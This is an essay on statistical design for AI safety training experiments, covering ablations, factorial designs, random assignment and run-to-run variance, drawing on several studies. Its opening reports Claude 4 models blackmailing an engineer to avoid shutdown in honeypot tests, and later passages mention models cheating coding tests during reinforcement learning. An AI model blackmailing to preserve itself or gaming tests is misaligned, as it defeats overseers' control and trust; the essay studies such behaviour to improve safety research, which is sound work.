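Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe the company's search for training data that would prevent this. They further trained Claude Sonnet 4 on various datasets and tested the resulting models in three honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The temptations were to blackmail someone, to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime.

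| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, with responses filtered for good behaviour (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with better-reasoned responses and the same filter | about 3% |
| The same method with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
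| Advice data made without revising the prompts | 2% |
| Advice data made without rewriting the final responses | 19% |

The rate was 22% without the extra training and 15% with it. This supports the claim that this round of training helped a little, but not that the good behaviour in the data caused the improvement, because the table has no arm with neutral data. Neutral data might have lowered the rate too. It might also have raised it, in which case the effect of the good examples, compared with neutral data, was larger than 7 points.

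The comparison between 15% and 3% is much better controlled. Both datasets used honeypot scenarios, and both were filtered to keep only transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. For the better dataset, Kutasov and colleagues generated the responses with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to respect established rules, then removed the instructions before training. The responses that passed the filter more often discussed ethics and values, instead of merely ignoring the chance to misbehave. So the way a response is written affects the result, even when the action in it is equally good.

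Kutasov and colleagues go further and say that the reasons matter more than the actions. That is plausible, but the added instructions could also have changed the length or tone of the responses. A control with equally long reasoning about something other than ethics would help to separate these explanations. They did rule out the number of transcripts as an explanation by repeating some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, which gave similar results. The 3% also comes from the best of the sets of instructions they tried, and the best of several noisy results tends to look slightly better than the true effect.

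In the advice dataset, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of it did as well as training on 85 million tokens of honeypots, which resemble the test much more closely. This result is useful in practice, but it can't show that giving advice caused the effect, because the two datasets differ in who faces the dilemma, in size and in how Anthropic produced them.

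Removing single steps from the pipeline comes closer to testing individual ingredients. In the last step, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Without this step the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no further training. Kutasov and colleagues credit the step with a 19-fold reduction, which is fair when the other steps are in place, but rewriting might not work as well on worse prompts or drafts. Removing the step also took out both a second round of editing and the use of the constitution in that round. To separate their effects, a control arm could have Claude rewrite the responses for clarity, without the constitution.

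Omitting the revision of the prompts gave 2%, which Kutasov and colleagues describe as "within error bars". They don't say whether the error bars cover the choice of test conversations or random variation between training runs, and they report no repeated runs. Suppose each figure comes from one model, and runs of the same recipe vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, which is within the range Yu and colleagues saw on their own test. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of nearly 6 points. The fall from 22% to 15% could easily be chance, the fall from 15% to 3% would be fairly convincing, and the gap between 19% and 1% would be hard to attribute to chance. Rates near zero have less room to vary, so 4 points is probably too high for the lowest figures, but only repeat runs could show by how much.

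### Several treatments under one name

Safety training often combines several methods. Anthropic's, as Kutasov and colleagues describe it, includes training on documents about its constitution, fine-tuning on carefully written conversations, and reinforcement learning in varied settings. A trial of the full combination can show that it works without showing which methods are needed. Testing each method alone is not enough either, because one method may change how well another works. A factorial design measures this effect, called an interaction, by training models with every combination of the methods.

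Two ingredients, each present or absent, give four combinations. Kutasov and colleagues tested three of them with a smaller Claude model. One version had only generic fine-tuning, a second had the constitution documents and generic fine-tuning, and two more had the documents and fine-tuning targeted at good behaviour. No version had the targeted fine-tuning without the documents. We can therefore learn what the documents add to generic fine-tuning, and what targeted fine-tuning adds when the documents are present, but not whether targeted fine-tuning needs the documents.

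Baines and colleagues' results for GLM-4.5-Air do contain all four combinations of the two ingredients, the Charter documents and the ambiguous fine-tuning examples. The outcome is again how often the model chose the Charter's crew.

| | Without the examples | With the examples | Effect of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 16% | 37% | +21 points |
| Charter documents | 33% | 90% | +57 points |
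| Effect of the documents | +17 points | +53 points | Interaction: +36 points |

On their own, the documents add 17 points and the examples add 21. If the two effects simply added up, the model with both would choose the Charter's crew 16 + 17 + 21 = 54% of the time. It did so 90% of the time, and the extra 36 points are the interaction. The documents' main effect, which is the average of their effects with and without the examples, is 35 points. This is about twice their effect without the examples (17 points) and well below their effect with them (53 points).

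The size of an interaction can depend on how the experimenter scores the answers. Before fine-tuning on the examples, the control model chose neither the Charter's crew nor the cheapest one in 77% of cases, and the Charter model did so in 52%. If we count only the cases where a model chose one of those two crews, both models chose the Charter's crew about 70% of the time before fine-tuning, so the documents alone had no effect by this measure. After fine-tuning, the Charter model chose that crew 93% of the time and the control model 40%.

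Factorial designs use runs efficiently, because every run counts towards both main effects. With two runs per combination, eight in all, the trial compares four runs with four for each ingredient. Testing the ingredients separately with four runs per arm would take twelve runs, even with a shared control arm, and wouldn't measure the interaction. However, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of a main effect, so measuring the interaction as precisely takes four times as many runs. Baines and colleagues have only one run in most of their combinations, so they can't put a reliable margin of error on the 36 points.

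Each added ingredient doubles the number of combinations, so five ingredients make 32. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five ingredients, all changes to the design or training of small language models and none related to safety. He trained a balanced selection of 16 of the 32 combinations, each with two seeds, and compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

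One of the changes was a gate on the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate words to one another. Sengupta made other layers narrower to keep the model's size about the same, so the experiment compared the gate with the extra width it replaced. Adding only the gate to the plain model lowered the loss by 0.019, about five times the standard deviation between repeat runs. But averaged over the 16 combinations, the gate raised the loss by 0.0018, which is within the margin of error. A developer who had tested the gate only on the plain model would probably have kept it.

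Training only half the combinations causes what statisticians call aliasing. With Sengupta's selection, the measured effect of each change is mixed with the joint effect of the other four, and more seeds cannot separate them because every repeat uses the same 16 combinations. The design is still informative if four-way effects are small, which is often true but is an assumption here. The selection also left out the model with every change except the gate. A developer therefore can't use the gate's near-zero average effect to decide whether to remove it from the full model, and would need to run the missing combination to find out.

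## Assigning runs to arms, and what chance adds when the experimenter controls everything

Fisher used a random draw in his tea-tasting experiment because nobody could make eight cups of tea exactly alike. Plots of land also differ in soil, and patients in medical history, before an experiment begins. In a training experiment, however, the developer chooses each run's starting model, data, settings and seed before launching it. If two planned runs differ only in the safety method, it is hard to see what differences random assignment could balance.

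Two such runs usually differ in more than the method. Runs launched in different weeks may use different revisions of the training code, different snapshots of a dataset or different hardware. Suppose a team trains four control runs in March and four treated runs in May, and in April somebody fixes a bug in the code that shuffles the data. Only the treated runs have the fix, so the comparison mixes its effect with the method's. If the team had chosen at random which of the eight launch slots got the method, the fix would favour neither arm on average.

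In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a new training objective makes models better at repairing a program with one wrong token. The models they studied can revise any part of a text instead of only adding to its end. They trained three models in each arm, one on four GPUs (the chips that do most of the computation) and the other two on two GPUs. If the number of GPUs affects both arms alike, it adds to the spread within each arm but not to the difference between the averages. They balanced the GPU counts by using the same arrangement in both arms, without drawing lots.

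Another comparison in the same study had only one model per arm, and the two models were trained on different types of GPU with different versions of a software library. After four rounds of revision, they differed by 1.6 percentage points. The objective may have caused the difference, but so may the hardware, the software or chance.

Leaving the maximum number of steps unset had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues did this for their main model, so the training software scheduled the learning rate, which scales each weight update, over about 20 million steps. When they stopped at step 2,000, the rate was still rising and had reached a tenth of its peak. Other models in the study had a schedule of exactly 2,000 steps. Using the main model in the comparison above would have given a gap of 7.8 points instead of 1.6, and they attribute most of the larger gap to the schedule.

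Random assignment balances whatever is already attached to a slot when the draw takes place, such as its machine, launch date and code revision, but not differences that arise because of the assignment, such as a schedule that is part of one arm's configuration file. If a team spends two weeks tuning the learning rate for its new method and leaves the control on default settings, every treated run benefits from the tuning, however the runs were assigned.

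Restarting disappointing runs causes the same problem. Suppose that runs of a recipe end with misbehaviour rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, all equally likely, and that the method has no effect. The control arm averages 0.5. In the treated arm, whenever a run ends at 0.6 or 0.8, somebody suspects a glitch, restarts it once with a new seed and keeps the second result. Half the treated runs then average 0.3 and the other half average 0.5, so the arm averages 0.4. The method appears to lower misbehaviour by 10 percentage points even though it does nothing, and more runs would make the team more confident in this false result.

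### Running the same run twice

An experimenter can copy a checkpoint and train one copy in each arm, so that both arms start from the same model. Whether this isolates the method's effect depends on how much the two copies drift apart for reasons unrelated to the method.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, measured this drift. They started with a small model (Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion weights) that earlier fine-tuning had taught to admit when it failed. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on an arithmetic puzzle about combining four numbers to reach a target. The reward depended only on solving the puzzle, so it did not directly encourage or discourage admissions. After 300 steps, they measured the disclosure rate, the share of failed attempts in which the model admitted failure.

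| What changed between the runs | Number of runs | Disclosure rate at step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | Identical |
| How the computer split up each batch | 6 | 18.6% to 84.8% |
| The type of GPU | 2 | 20.4% and 78.7% |
| The random draws after step 150 | 10 | 11.2% to 88.0% |

The first row shows that exact replay is possible. All five repeats matched bit for bit, even across two machines with the same type of GPU. A developer can therefore check whether a change of date or machine matters by rerunning an old control run on the new system and comparing the weights. Feng and colleagues did this before adding runs to a trial of a training penalty, and three replays reproduced the original checkpoints exactly.

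The second row is stranger, because its six versions are mathematically the same. Each update used 32 answers, which the computer processed one at a time, all at once, or in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The seed, the data and the update formula stayed fixed, and only the rounding errors differed. In a check that started from identical weights, a single update differed by about 2% between two ways of splitting the batch. Such a difference can eventually change a word in one of the model's answers. The model then learns from a different answer, which changes its later answers too. The share of puzzles solved varied much less across the six runs, from 33% to 46%.

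The ten runs in the last row started from one saved state at step 150, with the same weights, optimiser state and order of remaining puzzles. Only the random numbers used to sample later answers differed. The results ranged from 11.2% to 88.0%, the widest spread in eight such tests, four of which tracked how often a model used a neutral code phrase instead of an admission. This spread is not typical, since the median standard deviation across the eight tests was 10 points. Branching from the same run later, at step 240, gave a range of 17.7% to 53.0%.

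Suppose a developer copies a checkpoint, trains one copy with an honesty method and the other without it, and finds disclosure rates of 85% and 19%. The developer now knows both potential outcomes of one planned run, which Holland said was impossible for ordinary units. The 66-point difference is the effect of adding the method to that run. But regrouping the answers in a training batch can produce a difference of the same size, and that would be no reason to recommend a particular grouping as an honesty method. The effect on a single run is therefore well defined but close to useless for judging the method.

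### What a shared seed matches

In reinforcement learning, two runs that share a seed get the data in the same order and use the same random numbers to sample their first answers. Once the method has changed the weights, the same random numbers can produce different words, and the runs diverge.

How much a shared seed helps depends on the correlation r between the two outcomes in a pair. If both arms have the same standard deviation σ, the variance of the difference within a pair is

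2σ²(1 − r).

Compared with using two unrelated runs, pairing halves the variance if r = 0.5 and doesn't reduce it if r = 0. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that r could be low for disclosure. Across 20 runs, the models' ranking at step 150 had a correlation of only 0.14 with their ranking at step 300, although with so few runs the true figure could lie anywhere from −0.34 to 0.56. If a run's behaviour halfway through is such a weak predictor of where it ends, a seed shared at the start is probably a weak predictor too.

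A saved state from partway through training carries more information about how a run will end. In another set of tests, Feng and colleagues ran four continuations from each of eight states. All four from one state ended between 70.0% and 91.6%, and all four from another between 37.4% and 50.6%. Comparing treated and untreated continuations of the same state would remove the difference between those two states from the estimate, but the trial would then estimate only the effect of adding the method after that point in training.

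This sensitivity also occurs outside reinforcement learning. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a small image classifier, altered one slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Altering a single weight at the very start of training was enough to make the copies diverge. They measured the divergence by testing networks whose weights lie on the straight line between the two finished sets of weights. If those networks perform much worse than the two trained ones, training has settled on two distinct solutions. The same alteration had far less effect when they made it only 0.5% of the way through training.

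Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were generally orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, which is encouraging because most safety experiments start from a pretrained model. But more pretraining did not always help. When they fine-tuned the MultiBERTs models on two language tasks, runs from the checkpoints with the most pretraining separated furthest. Longer pretraining also reduced the stability of OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems. Their measure compares the models' solutions, not their behaviour, so two models that are far apart on it might still refuse the same requests. A team that wants to rely on shared seeds should first train a few pairs to estimate r for the behaviour it cares about.

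### From a list of runs to a recorded draw

Suppose a team has two computing clusters, each with room for four runs. It could assign the eight runs as follows.

1. Write the full list of runs before launching any. Each line gives a slot, with its cluster, launch time, code revision, data snapshot and seed. The seeds should be newly generated, because a seed that the team used while tuning the method may favour it.
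2. Group slots that are alike into blocks. Here each cluster is a block of four, and half of each block will get the method. A block of two is a pair.
3. Let a script choose the treated slots at random within each block, and save the script, its own seed and the result in a dated file. Nobody draws again because the result looks odd.
4. Launch the runs in the listed order, so that one arm doesn't finish before the other begins.
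5. Handle crashes by a rule written in advance, and have someone who can't see the arm labels apply it.
6. Include every launched run in the analysis, in the arm to which the draw assigned it.

Blocking deals with differences the team knows about. If one cluster tends to produce worse models, its effect cancels because each arm has two models from it. Random assignment within each block deals with the other differences between slots, including any that nobody thought to record.

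Failed runs cause most of the problems. When a machine breaks down, the simplest rule is to resume from the last checkpoint with identical settings. If the run has to move to another type of GPU, its outcome may change a great deal, as the GPU comparison by Feng and colleagues shows, but this doesn't favour either arm as long as breakdowns are equally common in both and the same rule applies. It can be hard to hide which arm a run belongs to, because the log of a treated run may show an extra penalty term. A script that restarts crashed runs automatically avoids this problem, because the restart doesn't depend on anyone's view of the method.

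A safety method might make training unstable, so that one treated run in four collapses and produces a model that writes gibberish. Because the method caused these collapses, dropping the collapsed runs would hide a problem that anyone using the method would face. Scoring them like any other run may be worse, because a model that writes gibberish never gives usable instructions for making a poison and would get a perfect safety score. The team should therefore decide beforehand how to score a collapsed model, for instance as the worst possible result, and separately report how many runs collapsed in each arm.

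Feng and colleagues had a milder case in their penalty trial. One seed's run exceeded the available memory, which changed how the computer split its batches. They excluded that seed before looking at any outcomes, so they couldn't have dropped it because they disliked its result. The exclusion may still not have been neutral. The penalty compares the model in training with a frozen copy of its earlier self, and holding that copy can take extra memory. If treated runs run out of memory more often, excluding them removes more runs from the treated arm. Dropping both members of a pair, as a paired analysis does, reduces this imbalance.

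### The randomisation test

A recorded draw also lets us analyse the results without assuming how outcomes are distributed. Fisher counted the ways to choose four cups from eight, and the same count applies when four of eight runs receive the method. If the method makes no difference, the eight outcomes would have been the same whichever four runs had received it. We can therefore relabel the runs in every way the draw could have produced and calculate the difference between the arms each time. The p-value is the share of relabellings that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. A two-sided test counts large differences in either direction.

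Suppose four treated models misbehave in 10%, 14%, 15% and 21% of tests, and four controls in 18%, 22%, 25% and 27%. The averages are 15% and 23%, a difference of 8 points. If any four of the eight slots could have been drawn for treatment, there were 70 possible draws. Only two of them give the treated arm an average of 15% or less. One is the actual draw, and the other swaps the treated model at 21% for the control at 18%. Reversing the arms in these two draws gives two more with differences of at least 8 points in the other direction, so the two-sided p-value is 4/70, or 0.057.

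If all four treated models had beaten all four controls, only the actual draw and the same draw with the arms swapped would give a difference at least as large in either direction, so the p-value would be 2/70, or 0.029. A four-against-four trial can't give a smaller p-value, however large the effect. In general, when the arms are equal in size, the smallest possible p-value is two divided by the number of possible draws. With n pairs there are 2ⁿ possible draws, because a separate coin toss decides which member of each pair is treated.

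| Design | Total runs | Possible draws | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | 6 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 against 4 | 8 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 4 against 4, in two blocks of four | 8 | 36 | 0.056 |
| 4 pairs | 8 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 6 pairs | 12 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 6 against 6 | 12 | 924 | 0.002 |

Blocking and pairing rule out some draws, which in a small trial can noticeably raise the lowest p-value the trial can reach. The team with two clusters has six ways to choose two slots on each, so there are 36 possible draws and the p-value cannot fall below 0.056. If the team insists on the usual threshold of 0.05, it needs more runs or a good reason to ignore the clusters. It cannot block the trial and then analyse it as if all 70 draws had been possible, because blocking ruled out 34 of them.

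Zhang and colleagues trained three models per arm. On the first round of repairs, the three models trained with the new objective fixed between 18.3% and 19.4% of the programs, and the other three fixed about 13.9% each. The difference was about 12 times the typical standard deviation between seeds. An exact test based on ranks still gave a p-value of 0.10, the floor for three runs per arm, and Zhang and colleagues rightly warn that this is not a null result. They also report a p-value of 0.004 from Welch's t-test, which can go below the floor because it assumes that the outcomes roughly follow a bell curve. Three runs per arm can't confirm that assumption, but the gap is so large compared with the spread that the conclusion doesn't depend much on it.

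Fisher's test examines the hypothesis that the treatment leaves every unit's outcome exactly as it was. For training runs this is almost certainly false, because even regrouping a batch changes the outcome. A more useful hypothesis is that the method matters no more than a meaningless change would, so that treated and untreated runs have the same distribution of outcomes. The test remains valid for this hypothesis if every run has its own randomly generated seed, because each set of four runs is then equally likely to have the four best results. The trial therefore has two sources of chance, the choice of seeds and the draw over slots.

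### Deliberate balance against a random draw

William Gosset, who published as "Student", objected to random assignment because it can leave the two groups visibly unbalanced (Kallus, 2020, *On the Optimality of Randomization in Experimental Design*). In the earlier example of runs A to D, a random draw could put the two best runs in one arm and the two worst in the other. A developer who could predict the untreated rates would treat A and D, leave B and C as controls, and measure the effect exactly.

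Kasy (2016), in *Why Experimenters Might Not Always Want to Randomize*, generalised the complaint. He treats the assignment as a decision, and supposes that the experimenter knows some traits of the units and wants the smallest expected squared error. A random design's expected error is an average over the assignments it might pick, so it can't be lower than the expected error of the best one. The experimenter should therefore find the best assignment and use it. In the slides for a later talk, *Causality and randomization* (2018), Kasy points out that nobody adds random noise to an estimate, and asks why anyone should add it to the assignment. In his view, a trial needs control over who gets the treatment, and the experimenter can have that control without using chance.

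The argument follows from its assumptions, but one of them is that the experimenter can calculate the expected error. Suppose that, without the developer knowing, A and D run on a newer cluster with a faulty library that adds 0.2 to their misbehaviour. If A and D get the method, the estimated effect is +0.1 instead of −0.1, and repeating the trial in the same way will give +0.1 every time. If a coin flip decides whether A and D or B and C get the method, the estimate is either +0.1 or −0.3, and its average is the true effect, −0.1.

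Much of the dispute depends on whether one judges the design before or after drawing the assignment. *Finite-Sample Optimal Estimation and Inference on Average Treatment Effects Under Unconfoundedness* (2017) explains that the best assignment is a fixed function of the known traits if one judges performance given the assignment actually used. If one judges the procedure before the draw, the best rule typically involves chance. Kallus likewise argues that minimising the worst-case variance still requires randomisation. In *Harmonizing Fully Optimal Designs with Classic Randomization in Fixed Trial Experiments*, Kapelner, Krieger and colleagues (2018) argue that randomisation beats pure optimisation under the criterion they favour, but that the best design lies between the two.

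One such compromise is to group runs into blocks or pairs and assign them to arms at random within each group. *The Optimality of Blocking Designs in Equally and Unequally Allocated Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports that Fisher's blocking is optimal in this sense, and *The Pairwise Matching Design is Optimal under Extreme Noise and Assignments* (2024) reports the same for pairs. Both results are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as the number of units grows, so they offer limited guidance for a trial of eight runs.

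The compromise can also favour balance too much. Flipping one coin to choose between "treat A and D" and "treat B and C" removes the bias, but it leaves only two possible assignments, so every result has a two-sided p-value of 1. Kallus addresses this problem with a design that minimises the worst-case variance while still allowing a randomisation test at a chosen significance level.

Kasy's approach helps less with training runs than with people. A school knows its pupils' earlier marks, which predict their later ones, so careful assignment can remove a lot of error. The runs in a trial share a recipe, and their seed numbers don't predict which runs will produce an honest model. Blocking balances the few traits that matter, such as the cluster, launch week and starting checkpoint. Beyond that there is almost nothing to optimise, while a random draw takes a few lines of code and keeps the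 developer's hopes for the method from influencing the assignment.

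## How much repeat runs differ, and how many a trial needs

The number of runs a trial needs depends mainly on how much models trained by the same recipe differ. Feng and colleagues measured this by training 20 models on their arithmetic puzzle, changing only the random seed. The models solved between 34.0% and 49.0% of the test puzzles and admitted between 25.7% and 90.3% of their failures.

All 20 runs started from the same model, which admitted 67.7% of its failures. After training, ten models admitted a higher share and ten a lower share. A team that trained only one model would therefore have been equally likely to conclude that this training makes models more honest about failure or less. The puzzle score would not have helped, because its correlation with the admission rate across the 20 models was about −0.03.

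The standard deviation of the disclosure rate across runs grew from 6 points after 15 training steps to 14 points after 150 and 18.5 points after 300. A developer who estimated the spread from short pilot runs of this recipe would have put it far too low.

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models, with a second task (finding the shortest path through a grid) and with PPO, a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

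| Model and task | Runs | Admitted failure | Solved | SD of admissions | SD of solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, arithmetic | 20 | 25.7–90.3% | 34.0–49.0% | 18.5 points | 4.7 points |
| OLMo-2-1B, arithmetic | 20 | 7.2–90.3% | 37.5–49.2% | 25.5 points | 3.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0–98.6% | 46–61% | 34.9 points | 4.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 19 | 0–77.0% | 15.0–56.1% | 28.1 points | 12.2 points |
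| Qwen2.5-32B, arithmetic | 8 | 5.6–62.8% | 30.2–61.9% | 23.8 points | 10.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, arithmetic, PPO | 8 | 67.3–81.4% | 22.7–26.3% | 4.7 points | 1.3 points |

The 32-billion-weight model had no earlier fine-tuning to admit failure, so Feng and colleagues asked for admissions in the prompt. Its range comes from a cautious keyword detector, and correcting for the admissions it misses changes the range to 17.3% to 100%. The two larger models also varied a lot in how many puzzles they solved, so the contrast between the two rates is weaker for them. The PPO runs had a small spread, but they also solved far fewer puzzles, so the algorithm may not be the reason for the small spread.

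A few other models showed no large spread. Feng and colleagues trained three runs each of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-4 and a distilled version of Qwen (one trained to imitate a stronger model). Phi-4 showed the opposite pattern: disclosure was uniformly high, while solve rates varied widely. The three Llama runs differed by 19.4 points, but three runs give only a rough estimate of spread. If Llama's true standard deviation were 18.5 points, the same as Qwen's, three runs would still land that close together about a quarter of the time. The distilled Qwen runs, which differed by only 7.6 points, are better evidence that some models are steadier.

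### Behaviour that training leaves open

A model's habit of admitting failure might be unusually fragile because of its subject matter. Feng and colleagues tested this with an unrelated phrase, "Thanks for the question." They added the phrase to half of the fine-tuning examples, chosen without regard to whether the example solved its puzzle. The resulting model used the phrase in 49% of its answers. They then ran reinforcement learning 20 times with a reward that ignored the phrase. Across the finished models, the share of answers containing it ranged from 0% to 90%.

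In another version, every prompt ended with "Marker: A" or "Marker: B", and the fine-tuning examples contained the phrase only after marker A. After the same reinforcement learning, 19 of the 20 models used the phrase every time they should have, and the other did so 99.3% of the time. The reward ignored the phrase in this version too, but this time the fine-tuning examples specified when to use it.

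Feng and colleagues conclude that behaviour varies most when training leaves it loosely specified. The comparison supports this, though some of the stability arises because a rate near 100% has little room to vary. Loose specification also can't explain all the variation. In another of their experiments, models learned to mark failure with one of four fixed sentences. The standard deviation across runs was 17.2 points with "Roses are red, violets are blue" and 8.8 with "A copper kettle rests on the kitchen shelf", even though both sentences are equally irrelevant and were taught in the same format.

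D'Amour, Heller and colleagues described the general idea before this study, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. Which of these models a developer gets depends on chance. Safety methods often target behaviour that the main training objective does not determine, so a safety trial may need many more runs than a trial of puzzle-solving would.

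### Fine-tuning by example

Fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples also gives different results from run to run, even though it doesn't feed the model's own answers back into training as reinforcement learning does. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instructions with no safety content. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and measured how many of the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench each model fulfilled. The largest difference was in a Llama model with 1 billion weights, which had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

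Some of that gap is probably noise in the test. Randomly sampled answers to 440 requests give a score with a standard deviation of up to 2 points, which alone would typically put the highest of five identical models 4 or 5 points above the lowest. The gap is also the widest of many that Fraser and colleagues examined. Their main conclusion holds despite both problems, because fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination they tried. Comparisons of smaller effects are less reliable. The Llama models were more harmful on average when their answers were sampled more randomly, but Fraser and colleagues note that someone with only one fine-tuned model might have concluded otherwise.

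In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-weight Qwen model to reason in Greek. They spent weeks comparing datasets and training schedules by their accuracy on a set of 1,000 Greek questions. Then they trained one configuration three times with different seeds, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. A 6.9-point difference between two kinds of recipe remained valid because it was based on 15 separately trained models instead of a single pair.

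The same three models all reasoned in Greek almost all the time. Here the test score varied and the side behaviour was stable, the reverse of what Feng and colleagues found, but the same explanation fits both results. Nearly every reasoning example in the fine-tuning data was in Greek, so the data specified the language very firmly, but it specified other things less well. For example, the models left out the requested final line in 10%, 41% and 3% of their answers, and the model with 41% also had the low score.

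### Why pretraining can look stable

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They studied 50 pretraining runs of small language models, ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Models of the same size had similar average accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and their learning followed a similar course. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers. Both were at the largest size, and in both the training loss had suddenly spiked.

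This is compatible with the wide spreads above, because an average can be stable while the answers behind it are not. Two models that each get 60 of 100 questions right may have as few as 20 correct answers in common. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds on individual answers and found a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.5, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Bui, Savova and Wang, 2025) found that fine-tuned language models varied significantly between seeds in both average scores and individual predictions.

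The choice of measure also matters. Multiple-choice accuracy depends on predicting text well, which pretraining trains a model to do over hundreds of billions of tokens. That study didn't measure any behaviour comparable to admitting failure. The closest measure was gender bias, and those scores varied a lot between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the bias tests are unreliable, which is plausible, but their data don't rule out real differences between the models.

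How much results vary between seeds depends on the behaviour, the recipe and the length of training, so a developer needs the standard deviation for the combination that the trial will use.

### Two sources of noise

Besides run-to-run variance, a trial's results contain sampling variance, because another sample of prompts and answers would have given the same model a different score. Suppose an arm has R runs and each answers its own random sample of M prompts. The variance of the arm's average is

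B/R + W/(R × M),

where B is the variance of the true rates between runs, and W is the variance of a single graded answer around its run's true rate. For answers graded yes or no, W is p(1 − p) for a run whose true rate is p, so it can't exceed 0.25.

M appears only in the second term, so adding prompts can shrink that term towards zero but doesn't change B/R. For a behaviour like disclosure, with a standard deviation of 18 points between runs, B is 0.18², or about 0.032, and W is about 0.2.

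| Runs in the arm | Prompts per run | Graded answers | Standard error of the arm's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300 | 1,200 | 9.1 points |
| 4 | 3,000 | 12,000 | 9.0 points |
| 40 | 30 | 1,200 | 3.1 points |

Using ten times as many prompts reduces the estimate's error by a tenth of a point. Spreading the original 1,200 answers over 40 runs cuts the error by two thirds, although each run's score is then very rough because it comes from only 30 prompts.

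Grading the same models again helps no more than adding prompts. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares two kinds of neural network that control an agent in a small grid world. Evaluating each run three times instead of once reduces the number of seeds needed to detect a 5-point gap between them only from 43 to 36, because most of the variance comes from real differences between the trained networks.

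A trial can also have too few prompts. In practice all runs usually answer the same prompts, and some prompts are harder than others, which adds a term C/M that extra runs can't reduce. If both arms answer the same prompts, this term cancels from the comparison to the extent that the method has the same effect on every prompt. Any part that doesn't cancel limits the precision of a trial with few prompts. *Memory or a Clock?* had 64 test maps, and for one of its two networks the uncertainty from the maps alone was too large to reach a precision of 5 points, however many seeds were trained.

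### When an analysis counts prompts as runs

Many analyses leave out B altogether. In the first row of the table above, an analyst who treats the 1,200 answers as independent will calculate a standard error of 1.4 points instead of 9.1. If a second arm of four runs gets a method that does nothing, the analyst will still find a statistically significant difference between the arms about three times in four, when the false alarm rate should be one in 20. Adding prompts makes this worse because it shrinks the calculated error but not the real one.

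*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) shows how easily such differences appear. The experimenters trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings and different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. A t-test over the whole course of training gave a p-value of 0.0016 for the difference between the groups. With five runs in each group, a randomisation test on one score per run can't give a p-value below 0.008.

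The fix is to reduce each run to one score before doing any statistics. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, report their results with and without this step. They studied models that learn to cheat on coding tests during reinforcement learning and then misbehave more broadly. They tested whether earlier training on documents that describe such cheating as acceptable prevents the broader misbehaviour. The error bars in their main chart are calculated from the pooled evaluation samples of all the runs in an arm. In an appendix, they acknowledge that this can understate the variation between runs, and they repeat the analysis with one score per run.

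Their conclusion held up. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36, so the documents had apparently made misalignment worse. Because the two ranges don't overlap, the randomisation test gave the lowest possible p-value for four runs against five, 1 in 126, or 0.008. However, the four runs appear to share one document-trained model, so the test doesn't account for how much repeating the document training might have changed the result.

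Researchers sometimes measure sampling variance because measuring variance between training runs is too expensive. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had seven models rewrite their own answers to sensitive questions to be safe but more helpful, then fine-tuned each model once on its rewritten answers. Retraining all seven from several seeds was beyond their budget, so they sampled answers to 50 prompts five times from two of the trained models. The share of prompts on which the new answers beat the original ones varied by only a few points. They write that this makes sampling noise an unlikely explanation for their results but "does not substitute for multi-seed retraining".

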